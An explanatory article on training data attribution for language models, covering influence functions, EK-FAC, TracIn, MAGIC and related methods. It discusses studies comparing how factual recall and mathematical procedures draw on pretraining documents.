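# One training example or many: where language models get factual answers and mathematical methods

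## What does it mean for an answer to come from one example or from many?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes an answer by picking a token, appending it and repeating. What the network retains from training is stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Unless the prompt includes a source or the model has a search engine, the answer has to come from the weights.

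A training program sets the network's weights by feeding it pieces of text and comparing its predictions with the token that actually follows. The loss at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to more text. The sum of the losses over a whole answer is the answer's information content in nats, so an answer of probability p carries minus ln p nats. Below, "document" and "training example" both mean one such piece of text, in practice often a block of about 512 tokens. The finished network holds only the sum of all those small shifts, with no index of its documents, so nobody can simply look up where an answer came from.

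Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text, which is mainly from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data is entirely public. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less text, such as example conversations and worked solutions, to shape how the model responds.

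Two questions serve as examples throughout. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked both of a model with 7 billion weights from the company Cohere. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world and its height, the model answered Mount Everest and 29,029 feet. When asked to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 step by step, it first calculated 7 - 4 = 3, then 3 * 7 = 21.

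The Everest answer is a case of factual recall, which means answering from information stored in the weights, with no calculation and no source in the prompt. A model can't derive 29,029 by reasoning, so some text must have supplied the number. The natural hypothesis is that a few specific documents did, and that the rest of the corpus contributed little. A model can instead answer the sum with a procedure, which is a method that applies to many problems of one kind. If it has learned the procedure for brackets and multiplication, it can answer this sum without having seen it before. On that hypothesis, the answer rests on a very large number of documents with similar calculations, each of which contributed a little and would have contributed about as much to (9 - 2) * 5.

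Ruis and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum, and a mathematical answer could in principle lie at the factual end. The model might have stored "7 - 4 = 3" and "3 * 7 = 21" as separate facts and combined them. In a web post on the study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues call this "not unthinkable" for such simple arithmetic, and a count supports this. Their arithmetic questions used numbers from 0 to 20 and had positive answers. If the numbers are whole, 4,200 problems of the form (a - b) * c fit these limits, and 210 remembered subtractions plus 400 remembered products would be enough to answer them all. A web-scale corpus could easily contain all 610 of those facts.

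### Why held-out questions no longer settle the matter

The standard way to check whether a machine learning model has learned a method or only stored answers is to keep some questions out of the training data and test the model on those. This works only if the questions stayed out. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the ways test items enter a large corpus: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from them, and public datasets include them. The K2-Horizon developers scanned their data for wording that overlapped with test items and removed the documents that matched. They report matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, but they note that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

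That gap is large. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the Olmo 3 training data for examples equivalent in content to a test problem but worded differently, using another language model to judge equivalence. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competitive programming problems in a CodeForces test set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They also fine-tuned models on reworded items from a set of reasoning puzzles, at the rate they estimate for real corpora (about 4 examples in 10,000), and accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other puzzles from the same set.

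Better filters would solve only part of the problem, because it is unclear what "kept out" should mean for a procedure. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines contamination (the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data) at three levels: exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution. In the running example, these would be "(7 - 4) * 7" itself, "subtract four from seven and multiply the result by seven", and any other small two-step sum. Removing only the first two leaves thousands of similar sums in the training data, but removing the third as well takes away the examples from which a model would learn the method. None of the three levels covers a page that mentions "7 - 4 = 3" in passing, though it supplies one of the two steps.

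Unseen questions are somewhat easier to find for facts, because facts have dates. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) obtained them by asking an older Olmo model about events after its release. Arithmetic problems can't be dated in this way. Ruis and colleagues therefore gave up on separating seen questions from unseen ones and instead estimated which pretraining documents had made each answer more likely.

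### Four claims about one document

Once attention moves to documents, "the answer came from this one" can mean several things.

- A document *contains* the answer if a reader could find it there. A page with the sentence "Mount Everest is 29,029 feet tall" qualifies. For the sum, the page would need both steps.
- A document is *sufficient* if the model learns the answer from it with no other document giving that answer. The rest of the corpus stays in place, since a model cannot learn the height of a mountain from one page without having learned English from others.
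- A document is *necessary* if the model loses the answer when someone removes that document and trains again. Obscure facts are the likeliest cases. One of the questions in the study by Ruis and colleagues asks when the Beinecke Library opened; if a single page in the corpus gave the year, the answer would probably depend on that page.
- A document may merely *raise the answer's probability a little*. A page of solved subtractions could do this for (7 - 4) * 7, and a page about other Himalayan peaks could do it for Everest.

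Whether a text contains the answer depends only on the text, while the other three claims concern the text's effect on the model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source "corroborative" if it supports an answer and "contributive" if it is a training source that influenced the model to produce the answer. For example, an atlas printed after the model was trained can corroborate its answer about the height of Everest but can't have contributed to it.

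Even within the training data, the sentences that most influence an answer are often not the ones that state it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took a finished model with 8 billion weights, trained it for one more step on a single sentence, and recorded how much the probability of a correct factual answer rose. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. Sentences picked by a method that estimates influence raised it by 0.90%, although for about half of the facts none of the top ten picks stated the fact. Some of these picks make sense. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top document was about a different man called Alemayehu, and the first name alone makes an Ethiopian city a good guess. The results show that a document can push a model towards an answer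 the document does not contain, but they are a poor guide to which sentences first taught the model a fact, because one extra step on a finished model understates the influence of documents whose fact it had already learned well.

A model can also get a question wrong even when a training document contains the answer. Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, so every answer had appeared in the training data at least once. The 7-billion-weight version still got 24 to 30% of the questions wrong, and the 32-billion version got 17 to 20% wrong. For rare facts, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations was right 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the model's own answers. If the classifier is a fair guide to what the model has stored, the errors come partly from failing to retrieve stored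 facts and only partly from failing to store them.

The claim that a training example was necessary for an answer is the one that misleads most easily. Suppose exactly two documents, A and B, give the height of Everest, and either is enough to teach it. Let v be 1 if the model answers correctly after training and 0 if it does not.

v(A and B) = 1, v(A alone) = 1, v(B alone) = 1, v(neither) = 0

If we remove only A or only B, the result stays at 1. If we remove both, the model loses the answer, so either document is enough. Someone who tested documents one at a time would conclude that the answer had no source.

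Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work this out for groups of any size. In their model, training examples fall into groups of interchangeable members. The first example from a group improves performance by a fixed amount ρ, and later ones add nothing. In any group of two or more, every member therefore has a leave-one-out score (the loss in performance when that example alone is missing) of zero, while removing the entire group lowers performance by ρ. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the examples could have been added, gives each of m members ρ/m instead, so A and B would each get half the credit. Bai and Zhi do not claim that real data fits this model exactly, and the all-or-nothing step seems doubtful for language models, where a second mention of a fact may well strengthen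 it. Still, in their experiments with image classifiers, the trained classifier got only 0 to 5% of test images right in classes from which it had seen no example. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers a similar case in copyright, where two owners have nearly identical data. Both have leave-one-out scores close to zero, so a scheme that paid by those scores would pay each of them almost nothing.

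An answer can also require more than one document. If one document says only that Everest is the tallest mountain and another gives only the height of Everest, a model that combines them to find the height of the tallest mountain needs both.

### Three senses of "many"

The claim that an answer comes from many documents is as imprecise as the claim that it comes from one particular document. It can mean that each document contributes little to the answer, that the documents behind the answer also help with many other questions, or that influence is spread fairly evenly, so the most influential documents account for only a modest share of the total.

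Size and evenness can give opposite answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten documents each influence the Everest answer by 1 unit. Ten others influence the sum, one by 0.5 units and the other nine by 0.05 units each. Judged by size, the sum draws on "many", because each of its documents has less influence than any document behind the Everest answer. Judged by evenness, the Everest answer draws on "many", because each of its documents contributes only a tenth of the total influence, while one document contributes more than half of the influence on the sum. These numbers don't measure sharing, which requires a comparison across questions.

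Ruis and colleagues found that, in the larger of their two models, with 35 billion weights, individual documents had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, and the same documents tended to help with different problems of the same type. Yet influence on the mathematical answers was slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents. They suggest that a model may have to be trained on a fact repeatedly before it retains it, which would spread the influence over the repetitions, but they also say that noise in the estimates could explain the difference in concentration.

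The Everest answer appears to come from more than one document. Documents containing it ranked 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th in influence for that question, so "one example" is shorthand for a few documents that state the same fact. They differ from the documents behind the arithmetic answers mostly in how many questions each one influences. One document containing "5 - 3 = 2" was among the ten most influential for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, although almost none of them require that subtraction. The top Everest document was in the top ten for 4 of the other factual questions, and it also contained the answer to one of them.

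### Where recall and calculation overlap

The distinction between recall and procedure is a matter of degree. Most adults recall 7 * 8 = 56 and calculate 17 * 8, but someone who forgets 7 * 8 can still work it out by adding 7 to 49. A language model could produce the same "56" either way. A longer solution can mix the two. In (7 - 4) * 7, the rule that brackets come first is general, while "3 * 7 = 21" may be a stored fact. Some documents state the formula for the slope of a line, so a model can recall the formula and then calculate with it.

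Models can also infer answers to factual questions. Chang and colleagues prompt a model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The most influential passage for the answer "Dutch" gives his birthplace, Amsterdam, but not his language. Dutch is a sensible guess for someone born there, and a model that has learned the link between birthplaces and languages could make the same kind of guess for thousands of other people.

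## How is an answer traced back to training data?

The most direct test of whether an answer depended on a document is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that document and comparing the two models. This takes too much compute for large models, because each document tested needs a separate training run. Ruis and colleagues studied a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, and testing each one this way would have taken 5 million pretraining runs per model.

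Randomness also complicates the comparison. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Researchers can average over many runs to show how a document affects models of this kind in general. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the starting weights and the order, so that any difference between two runs comes from the data, and measures a document's effect on one particular model. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) notes that retraining can begin from scratch or continue from the finished weights, and that for neural networks the two aren't guaranteed to give the same result.

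Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused an output. Most methods that avoid retraining the model use gradients. The gradient of a quantity is a list of numbers, one per weight, that show how fast the quantity changes as each weight increases.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an older statistical technique to this problem. They estimate how a model's predictions would change if a document counted slightly more or less in training, then extrapolate to the effect of removing it.

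Write θ for the network's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and J(θ) for the sum of the losses over all training documents. Assume for now that training finds the weights that make J as small as possible. Then add ε extra copies of z, where ε can be a fraction. With ε = 1 the corpus has a second full copy of z, and with ε = -1 it has lost z altogether. Training now minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

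and the best weights, θ(ε), depend on ε. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Since this holds for every ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how the slope of J along each weight changes as any weight moves. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

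dθ/dε = -H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Finally, let f(θ) be the log-probability of the answer. By the chain rule,

influence of z on the answer = df/dε = -∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the influence score. It estimates how much the answer's log-probability would rise if the corpus had one more copy of z, and removing z should lower it by about the same amount. (Koh and Liang minimise the average loss over n documents instead of the sum, so for them removal means ε = -1/n. The estimate comes out the same.)

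The first factor, ∇f, is the query gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the answer's probability fastest. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the document gradient, the direction that raises the document's loss fastest. The minus sign reverses it to the direction that lowers the loss. Without the middle factor, the score would measure how much a weight change that helps the model predict the document also helps it give the answer.

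H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the corpus, or what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The more a shift in the weights would raise the loss on other documents, the less one document can move the weights that way. Koh and Liang show why this matters with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 looks helpful for classifying a test image of a 7, although many of them in fact made the classifier less sure of the right answer.

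This account suggests why facts and methods differ. Few documents bear on the year a particular library opened, so a page that gives the year should easily shift the model's answer. But thousands of documents with subtractions already constrain how the model subtracts, so one more should change little.

The formula works well for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a model with a single minimum, to recognise handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one test image, removed each in turn and retrained the model. The changes predicted by the formula closely matched the actual changes.

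### A worked illustration

The formula gives a slope, which measures the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in training, whereas removing the document takes away all of its weight. An invented toy model shows how much the slope's prediction can differ from the actual effect of removal.

Suppose a single weight w stores one fact. Each document that states the fact adds a loss of (w - 1)²/2, which pulls w towards 1, and a penalty of 0.1w²/2 pulls it towards 0. With n documents, the total is smallest when n(w - 1) + 0.1w = 0, so w = n/(n + 0.1). With one document, w is 0.909, and removing that document reduces w to 0. With two, w is 0.952, and removing one reduces w only to 0.909.

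Suppose a method is the mean of 100 examples. Removing one that lies 1 above the mean lowers the mean by 1/99, or about 0.0101.

The first-order estimate of each change is the example's gradient divided by the curvature. For the fact with one document, the gradient has size 1 - 0.909 = 0.091 and the curvature is 1.1, so the estimate is 0.083. For the method, the gradient has size 1 and the curvature is 100, so the estimate is 0.010.

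| Example removed | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The only document for the fact | 0.909 | 0.083 |
| One of two documents for the fact | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| One of 100 examples of the method | 0.0101 | 0.010 |

The estimates put the three cases in the right order but understate the contrast. The only document that states the fact actually matters 90 times as much as one example of the method, but the estimates put the ratio at about 8.

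The reason is that the model has already fitted the document. At w = 0.909, the document's loss is close to its minimum, where the slope is shallow. Halving the document's importance would lower w only to 0.833. Nearly all of the collapse happens as the remaining half is removed, so a slope measured at full importance doesn't reveal it.

Language models have the same property at the level of tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 - p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The factor is 0.5 when that probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%. If the model learned a date well from a page, the page therefore has a small gradient at that date, and can get a low score even if the model would not have learned the date without it. Yu and colleagues propose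 using the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), which doesn't have this factor.

A real network may not behave like the toy model. It doesn't store each fact in its own weight, and other documents that share the same weights may limit the damage when one document is removed. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so a page the model saw once may still have a large gradient. But if the error is in the same direction as in the toy model, influence scores make facts with a single source look more like methods than they are.

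### From the formula to a model with billions of weights

Two assumptions in the derivation fail for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Many settings of the weights also fit the data about equally well, so H may have no inverse.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore interpret the score instead as an estimate of the result of adjusting the finished weights to lower the loss on the document, with one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving the weights. The formula is the same except that G + λI replaces H. G is a version of the curvature that is never negative, and λ, the damping, is a small amount of extra curvature added in every direction to ensure that an inverse exists.

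So for a large model, the score describes a small correction to the finished network, not the network that training without the document would have produced. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. This seriously limits its use for questions about procedures, since learning a general way to subtract could be such an event.

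G is also too large to write out. For 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Earlier methods avoided this by approximating the result of the inversion iteratively, but that often took thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes the matrix manageable in three steps.

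1. It treats the layers of the network as independent. All the entries that link a weight in one layer to a weight in another become zero, and each layer keeps a block of its own.
2. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is a product of two parts: the signals that enter the layer, and the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC starts by assuming that these parts vary independently, so two much smaller matrices can stand in for the block. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, and its block would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries. The two smaller matrices have 272 million between them.
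3. The small matrices supply a set of directions in the space of weights. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one afresh, which corrects part of the error from the second move.

Ruis and colleagues estimated the curvature of their 7-billion-weight model from 100,000 documents and still needed about 70 billion numbers to describe it. They had to simplify further by splitting each layer's matrices into two or four blocks and compressing the query gradients. On a 124-million-weight model, small enough that these simplifications weren't needed, scores computed with them had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with scores computed without them.

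These studies apply EK-FAC to only part of the network, though it could in principle cover more. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Grosse and colleagues compute influence only through the MLP weights and treat everything else as fixed, because MLP layers hold most of the weights and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. The second reason applies better to the Everest question than to the sum. Ruis and colleagues, who also use only the MLP weights, point to evidence that some forms of reasoning take place in attention. If so, part of the influence on a mathematical answer passes through weights that the scores don't cover, and a low score for a page of arithmetic is harder to interpret than a low score for a page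 of facts.

Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data. They took the query gradients from fine-tuned models, but took the curvature and document gradients from the same models before fine-tuning, so they did not score any worked solutions in the fine-tuning data.

Most of the remaining computation goes into the document gradients. Computing them for a whole corpus takes as much work as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues estimate costs millions of dollars. One of their solutions is to select 10,000 candidate documents per query by the words they share with it. In a study of procedures, this would bias the result, because it discards any page that teaches the method in other words or with other numbers. Their other solution is to compress the query gradients so that many fit in memory at once, then compute each document gradient only once for all of them. Ruis and colleagues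 did this, and memory limited them to about 80 questions per model.

### Cheaper methods and more exact ones

Other methods differ mainly in how they treat curvature and in whether they look only at the finished model or at the training that produced it.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do without curvature. When a training program takes one step on document z with learning rate η, it changes the weights by -η ∇L(z, θ). To a first approximation, the loss on the query then changes by

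-η ∇L(query, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If the product of the two gradients is positive, the step made the answer more probable. TracIn adds up these products over training. In practice, researchers compute them only at a few checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. This can make the estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Earlier methods define influence by a change to the training set, whereas TracIn divides the fall in loss during the actual training run among the training examples, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. If two pages give the same height for Everest, TracIn may give most of the credit to the page that came first in training, even though the model would have learned the height from the other page without it.

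A checkpoint from before the model learned a fact can reveal a document's influence that is barely visible later. In the toy model, the document's gradient shrinks from 1 at w = 0 to 0.091 at the end of training. Ruis and colleagues had only the final checkpoint of pretraining. With that checkpoint alone, TracIn reduces to one product of gradients and loses the advantage of using earlier checkpoints.

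Another group of methods compresses the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix reduces it from billions of numbers to a few thousand, while roughly preserving the products between gradients. *TRAK* (2023) introduced one such method and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the compressed gradients got longer, perhaps because some compression keeps the method from fitting noise. Too much compression reduces accuracy. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the top-ranked example matched the reference ranking in 68% of cases with 1,350 numbers per gradient, and in 26% with 450.

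Chang and colleagues used TrackStar, which builds on the same idea, for their factual questions. They computed a compressed gradient for every passage they wanted to search and stored these gradients in an index. They also estimated the curvature in a single pass over the data. The method can then compare any query with every candidate passage, without first selecting passages that share words with the query. Their training corpus had 365 million passages, compared with the 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues ranked, but the larger search depends on compressing each gradient much more.

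The most exact methods differentiate through training itself. Each training step computes new weights from the previous weights and the importance given to each document in the batch. Applying the chain rule backwards through all the steps gives the derivative of the answer's log-probability under the final weights with respect to any document's importance. This doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it accounts for when the model saw the document and the learning rate at the time.

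Suppose training in the toy model stops after one step from w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. Then w = 0.1, whereas without the document it would have stayed at 0. Differentiating through the step gives the correct difference, 0.1. The influence function assumes that training has finished, so it divides the gradient at that point, 0.9, by 1.1 and gives 0.82, about eight times too much. Its error can therefore go in either direction, depending on how thoroughly the model has learned the fact. If training continues to the minimum, both methods give 0.083. Even an exact derivative only estimates the effect of removing the document, because it measures the effect of a small change in the document's weight.

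Storing every intermediate state of a large model takes too much memory. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid this with a method called SOURCE. They divide training into a few segments, assume that the statistics of the gradients and the curvature stay constant within each segment, and derive a formula much like the influence function. Six checkpoints were enough in their experiments. Because the segments can correspond to stages of training, SOURCE can separate a document's effect in pretraining from the effect of later fine-tuning.

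MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly. It saves occasional checkpoints and repeats the training steps from the nearest one whenever it needs a state in between (*GUILD*, 2026). Each derivative covers every training document, so adding up the entries for any set of documents predicts the effect of removing that set. It covers only one query, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries at once. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's importance must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training set-ups need some changes to meet this condition. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues got accurate scores from MAGIC only for short stretches of pretraining.

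### Checking the scores by retraining

All of these scores are predictions about retraining, so the natural way to check them is to retrain. In the simplest test, researchers remove the documents with the highest scores for a query, train the model again, and see whether the answer gets worse by more than it does when they remove the same number of documents at random.

Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text, then removed 300 training examples and fine-tuned again. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 50 validation passages. It averaged 22.15 after they removed random examples, 22.45 after they removed the examples that ranked highest by gradient product, and 23.05 after they removed those that ranked highest by EK-FAC. The larger increase with EK-FAC supports including the curvature. The result is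 weaker evidence about pretraining, which would be too expensive to repeat dozens of times on a 35-billion-weight model.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the predictions more broadly. Bae and colleagues draw 100 random subsets of the training data and train a model on each several times to average out randomness. They predict how well the model trained on each subset will do on a query by adding up the scores of the subset's documents. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

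Suppose an attribution method predicts that four removals of training data will raise the loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the actual rises after retraining are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Only the last two are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8, although every prediction is about ten times too small. A method can therefore have a high LDS even when the sizes it predicts are wrong.

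Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.97 for MAGIC on a language model with 2 billion weights, when they removed random sets of 1% of its fine-tuning data. Earlier methods did no better than chance in the same test. But random removals of this size reveal little about facts with few sources. If two documents state a fact, a random 1% contains both about once in 10,000 draws, so a hundred such removals will almost never show what happens when both are removed.

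### Comparing scores between answers

Influence scores for facts and calculations are also hard to compare because the answers differ in length. A score of 1 means that the document raises the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, and a long answer has more log-probability to gain than a short one. Documents could get higher scores for a step-by-step solution than for "29,029 feet" just because the solution contains more tokens.

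Ruis and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the answer's information content in nats. Suppose the height of Everest carries 4 nats, and one document raises its log-probability by 0.02. Suppose also that a worked solution carries 10 nats, and a second document raises its log-probability by 0.03. The second document looks more important by raw score, but the first scores 0.005 per nat and the second 0.003.

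Dividing by the information content also keeps a model's confidence alone from pushing the score towards zero. When a model is almost certain of a one-token answer, the query gradient is small because it contains the factor 1 - p, but the information content, -ln p, is small too. At p = 0.99, these are 0.01 and 0.01005, so they nearly cancel. The division doesn't correct for the document gradient, which is small wherever the model has already learned the text well. Before reading through the top-ranked documents, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the overall size of the document's gradient, which removes part of this effect. They describe that step only for the reading, not for their comparison of how much influence facts and calculations receive.

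## What happened when factual and mathematical questions were compared directly?

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence scores to look for the training documents that contributed to outputs including factual sentences, maths word problems, code and conversations with an AI assistant. They used four models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion weights, and searched at least 10 million documents for most queries. Their results for facts and mathematics already differed, though they weren't trying to compare the two.

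One query was a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. For the smallest model, several top-ranked documents only repeated words such as "add". After skipping five of these, the researchers came to a legal text about whether the clips that secured an elevator counted as safety devices, which shares the word "clips" with the question but contains no mathematics. For the largest model, the top document solved a trigonometry problem. The next one added up how many friends each of four girls had and divided by four to get the average.

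Code gave a similar result. The researchers disguised a standard search algorithm by using single letters as variable names. An influential document for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C. For the largest model, one of the most influential documents contained the same algorithm in another programming language, with ordinary variable names.

For facts, the size of the model mattered less. The models completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", and influential documents for both the smallest and the largest model named the index. The top 100 documents for simple factual queries often contained the necessary information, whatever the size of the model. This may be because a document that states a fact usually shares words with the question, so it could rank highly even for a model that has learned little more than which words go together. In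 mathematics, whether a document shares words with the question doesn't reliably show whether it uses the same method.

For factual questions, Grosse and colleagues found that a document had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, influence fell almost to zero, so a document can state an answer plainly and still have hardly any influence on it. If this holds for Everest, "the tallest mountain in the world is Mount Everest" should help a model name the tallest mountain, while "Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world" should do little. This pattern fits the way models train, since they only predict later words from earlier ones.

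The influence also acted on different parts of the network, mostly the upper layers, near the output, for simple facts and famous quotations, and mostly the middle layers for mathematics and code. But when the researchers counted only the middle layers for the inflation query, the top document discussed trade deficits, consumer confidence and house prices without naming the Consumer Price Index. Even a one-line fact therefore seems to draw partly on general knowledge of its subject.

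These results gave no sign that any answer came from a single document. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. The answers carried far more than 1 nat of information, so one document could account for only a small part of an answer. For famous quotations, such as a passage from the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 documents all contained nearly the same text, which suggests that the model had learned the words from many copies. However, the comparison used only a few examples of each kind and did not adjust the scores for answer length.

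### The design of the 2024 study

Ruis and colleagues compared factual and mathematical questions directly in a study that appeared in November 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, pretrained on the same data. The researchers took six documents from every batch (the group of documents in one training step), for a total of 5 million documents and about 2.5 billion tokens. They calculated each document's influence on each answer using EK-FAC and divided it by the answer's information content in nats.

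Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Twenty of the mathematical questions, the same for both models, asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 - 4) * 7 for the smaller model and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one.

The researchers chose the two kinds of question by different rules. They tried each model on 100 math problems of a given type and kept the type only if the model got at least 80% right. They avoided fractions and had to limit the equations to positive solutions for the larger model to reach that level. For the factual questions, they made sure each model got half right and half wrong. The study therefore compares calculations the models do reliably with facts they only partly know, which could explain some of the differences it found.

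Also, when a model answers a question wrongly, the influence scores rank documents by how much they raise the probability of the wrong answer. For example, when Ruis and colleagues asked for the smallest member of the camel family, the larger model's answer was the dromedary, but the correct answer is the vicuña.

A similar caution applies to the mathematical answers, because the scores cover all of the working. One question asked for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The smaller model correctly found differences of -19 and 19, which give a slope of -1. It then added a meaningless step, multiplying the ratio by -1 "to reverse the direction of the line", but still ended with -1. A document could get a high score by making that step more likely.

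### Shared influence across questions

If a model answers slope questions with a general method, the documents that help with one slope question should also help with the others. Ruis and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between the lists of 5 million scores for pairs of questions. The correlation is 1 if the two lists are identical apart from their scale and average level, and 0 if a document's influence on one answer doesn't help predict its influence on the other.

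For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. For the larger model, the average between factual questions was 0.03. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, so the sizes of the correlations are more informative than the paper's very small p-values.

The researchers also counted the pairs of questions with an unusually high correlation. For each mathematical task, the threshold was the highest correlation between any question of that type and any question that required no mathematical reasoning. This was 0.30 for the larger model's slope questions. They set the threshold for facts similarly, using correlations with other groups of questions.

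| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 | below the threshold |

The large contrast between slope problems and factual questions is the study's best evidence that the model draws on the same documents for many problems. Ruis and colleagues say these documents supply "procedural knowledge", or knowledge of how to carry out a method. They suggest that developers may not need to cover every possible problem in the training data and could concentrate on good demonstrations of many methods.

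However, questions that required different kinds of mathematics mostly showed no correlation, even though slope questions also involve arithmetic such as subtraction. If the models used one general store of arithmetic for all of these questions, more overlap would be expected. Instead, the correlations show one set of documents that helps with slopes and another that helps with two-step sums.

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether the correlations arose simply because slope questions all look alike. They used control questions that resembled the others but required no calculation or recall. One was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the smaller model's slope questions. Another control described a mountain called Wirtu on the planet Zog, gave its height as 29,029 feet and asked how tall it was.

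These controls show that the word "slope" and a few numbers are not enough to produce the correlations between slope questions. For linear equations, however, two controls, one about children on a bus and one about marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38, higher than the average of 0.16 for the equations themselves. Ruis and colleagues conclude that mainly superficial similarities explain the correlations between the equations. The results for the other three of the four combinations of task and model still support shared procedures.

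Even in those three, wording had an effect. For example, two slope questions had a correlation of 0.89, and their text and worked answers were identical except for the numbers. Another pair had a correlation of 0.55, although both answers were -22, and the second answer had fewer line breaks.

The arithmetic examples show how hard it is to separate the causes. The correlation was 0.94 between (5 - 3) * 12 and (4 - 2) * 15, but only 0.49 between (5 + 6) * 10 and (6 + 10) * 6. All four problems use the same procedure, brackets first and then multiplication, so it can't explain why one correlation is almost twice the other. In the first pair, the working is worded almost the same way in both answers, and both multiply a number by 2. The second pair is less similar in both its wording and its numbers.

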